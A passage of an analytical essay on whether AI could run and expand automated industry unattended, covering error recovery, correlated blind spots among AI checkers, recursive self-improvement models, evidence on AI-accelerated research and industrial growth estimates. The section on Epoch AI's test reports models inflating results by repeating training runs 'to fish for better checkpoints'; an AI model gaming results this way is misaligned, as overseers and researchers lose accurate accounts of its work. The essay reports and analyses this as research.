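| 99.9% | None | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 95% | 61% |
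| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The last two rows match because making a hundredth as many errors has the same effect as missing only a hundredth of them. By the formula alone, accuracy is worth as much as recovery. But Cotra's test of self-sufficiency includes the word "indefinitely", which makes recovery more important. However accurate a manager is, it will eventually make a mistake, and greater accuracy only delays the first one. Recovery can keep the number of uncorrected mistakes from growing.

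An enterprise that made 1,000 decisions a day with 99.9 per cent accuracy would make about 30 errors a month. If it caught 95 per cent of them at once, 1.5 a month would remain, adding up to 18 in a year if left uncorrected. If a monthly audit found half of the accumulated errors, the total would level off at about three before each audit.

An AI can run an enterprise for months without supervision only if the enterprise survives each mistake until somebody finds it. Making too many candles does little harm, because the surplus can sit in a storeroom for a year, but a glass furnace that goes cold for a few days may never work again. An AI designing its own plants could improve its odds without becoming any smarter, by keeping spare parts and fuel and trying each change on one site before making it everywhere.

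### Would the checkers miss the same things?

Other AI agents can help catch errors by checking the work. If each checker independently misses 5 per cent of errors, two together miss only 0.25 per cent, and three miss about 0.01 per cent. But if 2 per cent of errors are of a kind that no copy of the model can detect, those errors will get through however many copies check.

Evidence from an older model, GPT-5, suggests that such blind spots are common. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, where it succeeded about half the time overall, all six attempts would have failed on one task in 64 if failures were purely random. Instead, all six failed on about a third of those tasks, so asking another copy would often have produced another failure. But checking can be easier than doing, and an agent that can't write a good maintenance plan may still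 notice that a bad one leaves out the pumps.

The shop experiments gave mixed evidence on whether an AI supervisor helps. Discounts fell by roughly 80 per cent after Claudius was given an AI chief executive, according to CalcSnippets. The newsroom kiosk also had an AI chief executive but still went broke. Models from different companies might share fewer blind spots, but they learn from much of the same text.

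Instruments can reveal mistakes that all the agents share. A flow meter, for example, can show that a valve is open when every agent in the plant believes it is shut. Physical production offers many such checks, from weighing deliveries to testing finished chips, and in this respect a factory may be easier to run unattended than a research programme. But the agents have to believe the meter, and Fable 5.2's year of suspicion shows that they might not.

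### Cooling, laboratories and power grids

AI already controls some physical operations for long periods, within limits that people set. In 2018 Google let software run the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy. After some months it was saving about 30 per cent of the energy used for cooling. A local controller checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, who could take over at any time. Simpler rules could also replace the AI and keep the servers cool on their own, so the plant did not depend on it. The AI had no part in repairing the chillers.

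Laboratory work involves more physical handling. At the University of Liverpool in 2020, a mobile robot carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. It used each batch of results to choose the next experiments, and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started with. People had chosen the ingredients and decided what counted as success.

A laboratory at Berkeley reported in 2023 that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They attributed the mistake largely to the laboratory's software, which had misread the X-ray patterns it used to identify the compounds. The robots had mixed and heated the powders without trouble, but the laboratory had not caught the software's error.

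On power grids, software adjusts the output of generators every few seconds, and relays cut off faulty lines far faster than a person could. People still staff the control rooms day and night to plan outages, deal with unfamiliar faults and restart the system after a collapse. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program at an Ohio utility stalled. When the main server failed, a backup took over as designed, but it also took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The operators didn't know they had lost their alarms, so when outside callers warned them of trouble on the lines, they trusted their screens instead. About 50 million people lost power that afternoon.

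## Recursive self-improvement: from better software to better factories

The full claim is that a superhuman AI would improve its machines and itself, as well as run its factories. I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965, imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

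The argument rests on an unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one no harder. In most fields, people find the easy improvements first. Suppose the second improvement is three times as hard as the first, and the improved machine is twice as good at design. The second improvement then takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows even though the machines keep getting better. An explosion is still possible if improvements get harder, but only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty does.

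### Three loops

How quickly improvements build on each other also depends on what the AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. Better software makes the AI more capable on the same chips. Better chip technology lets the same number of chip plants produce more computing power. Robots can also build and run more chip plants, which increases the number of chips. In each case, the improved AI can then do more of the same work.

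| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other code | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Many months to adapt plants and make enough new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chip plants | Years to build a plant | About 80% |

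The three researchers put the chance at about 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. These figures are their own judgments and assume that AI has fully automated the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way.

The delay in chip technology comes mostly from replacing old chips. A plant can start on a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, since AI companies can record their own staff at work and the work happens entirely on computers. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, so it would probably be automated last.

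The first loop could therefore finish before anyone builds a new factory. It would produce a much more capable AI that still depended on people for its chips and electricity.

### When does progress speed up?

A simple model makes Good's hidden premise precise. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research effort. Efficiency grows at the proportional rate

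*g* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with *A* gives *g* = *c* · *A*^(λ−β), so progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning λ/β exceeds 1.

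With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes almost three and a half years. In the first case the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years, so something the formula leaves out must eventually stop the growth. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings, before it reached physical limits.

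The ratio λ/β is also the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, each time research effort doubles. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The ratios in both cases above, 1.5 and 0.67, fall well inside that range, so we can't tell from history which is closer to the truth.

### Researchers need computers too

The model also assumes that research effort depends only on the number of AI researchers. But they have to test their ideas by training AI models, which uses computing power. Suppose that researchers and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. If the number of researchers rises fourfold and they have to share the same computers, effort only doubles.

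This halves the effective value of λ. In the favourable case, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while β stays at 0.4, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times. A shortage of computing power can therefore make a loop slow down when it would otherwise speed up. More chips would help, but they arrive through the other two loops, with delays of many months or years.

Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many computers are available. If a research project takes 90 days of thinking and coding and 30 days of waiting for results, an AI that thinks and codes ten times as fast would finish in 39 days instead of 120, but even unlimited thinking speed could not reduce the total below 30 days.

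A superhuman AI could choose its experiments better and learn more from small models, which train quickly. How much this would help depends on how reliably results from small models hold for large ones. Some methods work only at large scale, and an AI could discover those only by training large models.

### What AI contributes to AI research now

Most of the evidence on the software loop comes from the companies trying to build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff answered a poll about their output, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times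 as much as they could have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the increase in code that coding agents had at least doubled what each Anthropic researcher got done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

AI does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

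Agents have also designed their own experiments. In one project, they looked for ways to close the gap between how well a strong model performs when a weaker model supervises it and how well it performs when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

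Anthropic acknowledges that its models are still much worse than people at choosing goals. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model from five months earlier. The increase shows that the models are improving, but because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that the models have better judgment than researchers.

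### Is Anthropic already speeding itself up?

METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. Their main finding, reported in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of model training.

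If those estimates are right, each researcher must have become far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training, and METR was confident that computing power had not started to grow faster. If the two had contributed equally, software progress would have to triple for the overall rate of progress to double. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to rise 2.5 times. If experiments also matter as much as researchers do, research labour must rise by the square of that increase, or roughly six to nine times. Cotra also allows for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

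Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging λ and β.

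The public figures also have another possible explanation. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's progress sped up only once, by about the same factor, a year later, and it may have been catching up by using the same method.

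OpenAI's data is similarly ambiguous. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that two years of ordinary human research and a delayed increase in the size of training runs may have lowered the loss at the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around that time as the result of two years of research.

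Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Broad indices of capability don't show the sharp break of February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

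### A test that AI failed

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test models on a whole research project instead of its parts. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, asked them to invent a training technique, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and Epoch AI credited it with 15 per cent after allowing for this.

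Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In a self-improvement loop, this could do more damage than a simple failure, because each generation would build on results that were only luck. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but didn't match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the original paper.

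This test is small because Epoch AI used only one invention as its benchmark, and most human researchers would also fail to match a good paper on demand. The failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because an AI that can't run a project alone can still greatly speed up the people who do. But they count against treating that estimate as a measurement of Good's loop. In the model above, *L* rises with *A* only if AI can do all of the research. While people still choose the questions and check the answers, their time limits how much AI labour the company can use.

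Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from this evidence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September before METR's assessment came out, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, written in November, Davidson (2026) said that a doubling of speed rules out the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, and that progress after full automation "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

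### What is the "self"?

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI, objects that the "self" in self-improvement is unclear. At Anthropic, an organisation of people and machines is improving, rather than a model that rewrites itself. One Claude model writes code, which the company uses to train a different model on computers that other companies built. Anthropic's staff choose the goals and pay for the electricity.

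The mathematics holds despite this objection, because it only requires that better AI leads to more research effort, and a loop can run through many separate things. But what the evidence shows depends on what counts as the "self". An AI that trains its own successor has closed the loop if the "self" is only the model. If the "self" includes everything the model needs to run, the loop stays open until AI can also improve the chip plants, power stations and robots.

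### AI in chip design and plant operation

AI already does some of this physical improvement. In 2021, researchers at Google described a system that uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, though other engineers disputed whether it was better than existing software. Google's AlphaEvolve has language models rewrite programs and keeps the versions that test best. In 2025, it removed some unnecessary circuitry from the design of a future chip. It also made one part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

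The last result shows that a large improvement to one component does little for the whole if that component was a small part of the work. The same is true in plant operation. If cooling takes a tenth of a data centre's electricity, the 30 per cent that Google's software saved on cooling is only 3 per cent of the total, and even a perfect system could not save more than 10 per cent. For progress to continue, the AI would have to keep finding improvements in one component after another.

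A superhuman AI might get larger gains from reorganising human work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that constant advice from an AI could double each worker's output, better management could triple firms' output, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold with existing technology.

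That seems optimistic. The best firms also have better equipment and products, which advice alone can't give to everyone, and ten times as much output would need far more raw material and power. The gain would also happen only once. More importantly for unattended operation, it would depend entirely on people, so a superhuman AI's first big improvements to industry could make people more useful to it for a while.

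### Learning by making

Industries usually get cheaper as they grow. On an experience curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If cost halves after *d* doublings, then it falls in proportion to *Q*^(−1/*d*), where *Q* is the total made so far. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of *d*:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
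|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Economy as a whole | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The figure for robots is weak because it comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't publish its data. Todd assumes that the cost of a humanoid falls by a fifth with each doubling, which corresponds to a *d* of about 3.

When robots build robots, lower production costs also speed up growth. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same workforce can make twice as many in a month. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. The table below applies this to ten doublings, which multiply the number of robots by about 1,000. Its unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

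| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| Growth rate never changes | 1.00 | 10 |

In the slowest of the three accelerating cases, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, as in the favourable case for software.

### Why industry might have the stronger loop

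Software research has the shortest delays, but Davidson and colleagues think that chip production is much more likely to accelerate. On a fixed set of chips, AI can do more thinking only if its software gets better, so all the growth has to come from new ideas, and it slows down if finding them gets harder too quickly. But twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so their growth can continue at a steady rate without new technology, and even a small improvement in the robots makes it speed up.

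To speed up, a software loop needs λ/β to be greater than 1, whereas a robot loop only needs it to be greater than 0. The figure of 3 for the whole economy in the table of sectors corresponds to a λ/β of about one-third. At that value, a software loop would slow towards a halt, while a robot loop would finish ten doublings in less than half the time it would take at a constant rate.

This argument depends on closure. If people still have to make some of the parts, doubling the robots doesn't double the output, and the loop can run only as fast as those people work. The argument also depends on raw materials. As mines run down, each tonne of metal takes more effort to extract, which works against the experience curve. Davidson and colleagues point out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. But past industries took decades to grow as much as a robot economy might in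 a few years, so prospectors and engineers had more time to respond.

Experience curves can also mislead when used as forecasts, because they show that cost falls as production rises, but not that production causes the fall. Suppose general scientific progress makes a product 10 per cent cheaper every year, and the total number made happens to double every two years. The cost then falls by 19 per cent with each doubling, and the data fits an experience curve perfectly. If robots made the total double every two months, extending the curve would give a fall of 19 per cent every two months. But the cost would still fall by only 10 per cent a year, because scientific progress was causing the fall.

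The truth is probably between the two. Workers and engineers learn from making things, and a superhuman AI could learn more from each robot it built, since every robot could report its own faults. It would also do more research in a year than people do. But manufacturers learn some things by waiting to see what happens.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Wear and decay are the clearest examples. The longest creep tests, which measure how steel for power stations slowly stretches under heat and load, run for more than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Chipmakers commonly run sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to bring out faults that would take years to appear in normal use. Such shortcuts work well when engineers already understand how the part fails. They can give misleading results when heat causes a fault that would never happen in normal use, or when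 the test leaves out the real cause, such as damp.

Running more tests at once solves only part of the problem. Running a thousand gearboxes for a month will reveal rare manufacturing defects, but not what happens to a gearbox in its second year. An AI could test many designs side by side and get new results every week, but if each design builds on the results of the one before, five rounds of two-year tests still take ten years.

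Fast growth makes this delay a bigger problem. Suppose the number of robots doubles every six months and it takes two years to find out how a new gear wears. The number of robots would grow 16-fold during the test. If the AI put the gear into every robot it built in that time, 15 out of 16 robots would contain it by the end, and a serious flaw could cripple nearly the whole workforce at once.

Better simulation would reduce the number of tests. A superhuman AI might predict wear from the physics of the material far more accurately than engineers can now, and would then need experiments mainly to confirm its predictions. It could also avoid long tests by using well-known materials, making parts thicker than necessary and replacing them early, which would save time but sacrifice some efficiency. Other improvements, such as a shorter route for a delivery cart or a quicker way to tighten a screw,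 can be evaluated the same day.

Slow experiments therefore weaken the case for rapid acceleration more than the case for growth. The AI could keep building robots with the old gear design while it tested a new one.

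## How fast a fully automated economy could enlarge itself

Industry could grow very quickly even if an AI never improved its machines, because an automated economy can make its own workers. Suppose a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists. If it builds ten more lathes, they stand idle until somebody finds and trains ten more machinists. If robots replace the machinists, the workshop can build ten more lathes and ten more robots, which make a second workshop. The two workshops can then build two more in the same time.

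The shortage of workers affects how the whole economy uses its output. Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Physical output therefore takes decades to double. The usual view among economists that rich countries can keep growing only through new ideas also assumes that workers cannot be manufactured.

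### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought divides an "industrial explosion" into three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People following an AI's instructions | A single rise of about tenfold |
| Robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that copy themselves | Doubling in days or weeks |

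One of the two rough estimates behind the one-year figure starts from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints "billions" instead of "trillions"). At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to reproduce their own value. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast.

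The other estimate starts from a robot's payback time, estimated at about five months, and adds the cost of new factories. A robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the factories have to double in one year, this part of the robot's cost is ten times as high. Including it raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, or about one year if AI does the engineering cheaply.

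Neither method is precise, and elsewhere the same note puts the first doublings at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

The figure for nanotechnology comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex things can copy themselves quickly, though these animals do so without having to smelt steel or etch chips. Davidson and Hadshar also extend experience curves until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and get doubling times from a few days to less than a second. The last figure is absurd, which suggests the curves can't hold that far.

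### What each industry needs from the others

Estimates for robot factories can draw on much better data, the input-output tables that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

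John von Neumann, who also devised the self-copying machine, worked out how fast an economy of this kind can grow. In his model, described in QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an economy can't use more of any good today than it produced yesterday. The maximum growth rate is the fastest steady rate that satisfies this condition for every good.

If nobody consumes anything, output has to cover materials, wear and new capital:

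*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit of output, *A* gives the materials an industry uses, *D* the replacements for what wears out, and *K* the buildings and equipment it must have. Rearranging gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K* *x* = (1/*g*) *x*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The matrix on the left works out how much every industry must produce, counting all its suppliers, to build the capital for a given amount of new output. On the fastest growth path, multiplying *x* by this matrix changes its size but not its proportions. Mathematicians call the multiplier an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue gives the maximum growth rate: if it is 1.25 years, *g* is 1/1.25, or 0.8 a year.

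### A machine that makes machines

Suppose a simplified economy has only one good, and each machine produces one new machine's worth of output a year, of which 0.2 goes on materials and 0.1 on repairs. That leaves 0.7 of a new machine per existing machine per year. If new machines start work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 per year and doubles in ln 2/0.7, or about one year.

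Now suppose a new machine takes half a year to install. The machines that start work today come from the output of half a year ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−0.5*g*). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

*g* = 0.7 · e^(−0.5*g*)

The solution is about 0.54, so doubling takes 1.3 years. The table gives doubling times for other lags and for more productive machines.

| New capital per unit per year | No lag | Half-year lag | Two-year lag |
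|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 7 | 1.2 months | 3.7 months | 8.5 months |

Machines that are ten times as productive cut the doubling time to a tenth if there is no lag in building plants, but only to about a third if the lag is two years. An AI that designed much more productive machines but couldn't build plants any faster would therefore lose most of the benefit.

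### Binder's estimate

Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. It assumes that robots and AI have replaced all the workers and that nothing else about production has changed. In this model, a robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces the mental work of more than a hundred workers. That number of workers depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

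The result also depends on how many hours the plants run. At what Binder calls emergency utilisation, every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, except for stops for maintenance and cooling. The table compares this with plants that never stop. Each row adds one adjustment to those above it.

| Adjustment | Growth rate, emergency utilisation | Doubling time | Growth rate, no stops at all | Doubling time |
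|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 a year | 0.8 years | 1.38 a year | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 | 0.6 years |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 0.7 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two cases. The emergency column seems the safer guide, since even the best lights-out factories stop for repairs.

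The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at emergency utilisation rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before the later adjustments. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Machinery's share rises from 1 to 17 per cent, and construction's from 5 to almost 20 per cent.

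Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders add materials gradually, the average material waits only about half the construction time, so a six-month lag allows for a one-year build. Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the lag for structures were two years, the growth rate would be about 0.48 per year before the adjustment for mining and energy, and the economy would still double in less than a year and a half.

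### Starting with the wrong industries

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only when its industries are in the right proportions, and today's economy has too many shops and too few machine-tool makers for that. Binder therefore also modelled the shift to those proportions, using a coarser table of 71 industries and requiring that people's consumption never fall below its present level.

Machinery and metals can double within months because they are small now. Electricity is slowest because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. Binder takes energy as the best single measure of the economy's size. At emergency utilisation, with half of output reinvested and a half-year lag, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Under most plausible combinations of these assumptions, the first doubling takes four to five years. It takes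 almost seven if the economy reinvests 30 per cent and the average lag is a year.

Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and houses contain little that a machine factory needs.

Investors could start very small without losing much time. In a simpler model, a self-copying sector that receives 13 per cent of GDP each year doubles the economy's total output in about five years. With 0.1 per cent, the doubling takes only about twelve years, because the sector itself doubles every year or so and soon makes up for its small start.

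These years all come after full automation, so they don't include the time needed to invent robots that can do the work.

### Methods from 1947

American factories in 2017 used a lot of equipment to save labour, which was expensive. If robots made labour cheap, other methods would allow faster growth. Removing offices, drivers' cabs and other things needed only by human workers raises Binder's growth rate to 0.88 a year, even after accounting for lags. Better management, lighter equipment with a shorter life and a shift towards labour-intensive production raise it further to 1.28, which means doubling every six and a half months.

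The economy could grow even faster with older production methods. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because factories have replaced workers with ever more machinery. When he allowed each industry to use methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, the highest rate was 1.84 a year. With all these changes, his central range for the doubling time is four to eight months.

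The saving on offices is fairly certain, but the rest is much less so. The estimated shift towards labour, for instance, relies on studies of small wage changes, which Binder extends to a fall of more than 90 per cent in the cost of labour. A steel mill that used fifty workers instead of a modern mill's five would also need robots to do far more varied manual work, which they are worst at.

### Running on sunlight

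Switching away from fossil fuels would slow growth at today's costs. Before accounting for lags, Binder's estimate of the growth rate is 0.79 a year with the present energy mix. At projected 2030 prices, it falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At 2023 prices, the rate with solar and batteries is 0.37, a doubling time of 1.9 years.

The headline rate of 0.59 includes a doubling of mining and fuel costs but not this full switch, which would slow growth much more. With similar lags, the solar economy at 2030 prices doubles in about 1.7 years instead of 1.2. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes four hours of storage, which won't last the night. Binder agreed when a reader raised this.

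He then asked how much faster an economy could grow with better technology. An energy system's payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day.

Most of the material in a present-day solar panel protects it outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, year-old panels would supply almost none of the power, so panels wouldn't need to last longer than that. Binder's design is a thin plastic film that unrolls across the ground, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, and lasts for one year. Batteries made mostly of iron store power for the night. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used directly to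 make it.

The factories that make the film also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so they have had little output over which to spread that energy, and the payback time *T* rises with the growth rate. In days,

*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*, where *g* = 1/*T*

This gives a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, which means doubling in 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, it ranges from about ten days to a month.

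That limit applies only to the energy system. In Binder's tables, making energy free raises the whole economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit it. Doubling in weeks would need similar improvements in every other essential industry, including chips and robots, and Binder says these are harder to work out from basic physics.

The solar design is also untested. Nobody yet makes its solar cells on a large scale, and one battery catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours. Binder relied on an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to size the factories.

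### Ores, oil and heat

Growth also uses up the best deposits. Copper is the most limiting of the common metals. Ore mined in 1900 was about 2 per cent copper, but today it is about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital means mining about as much again. Binder estimates that the ore would then be 0.37 per cent copper, and each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, the ore would be 0.15 per cent copper, and each tonne would need 3.3 times as much equipment as today.

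In rock containing less than about 0.1 per cent copper, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming grains of its own, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, whose ore is plentiful, could replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores lower Binder's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. But at a doubling time of 1.2 years, the economy would grow tenfold in four years, and in that time it would have to redesign its motors, transformers and wiring while building them faster than ever.

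Oil would run short sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. With today's methods, doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold at least 2,500 billion. An economy could make liquid fuel from coal or gas instead, as a reader of the series noted, or switch to electricity. There is enough coal for many doublings, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

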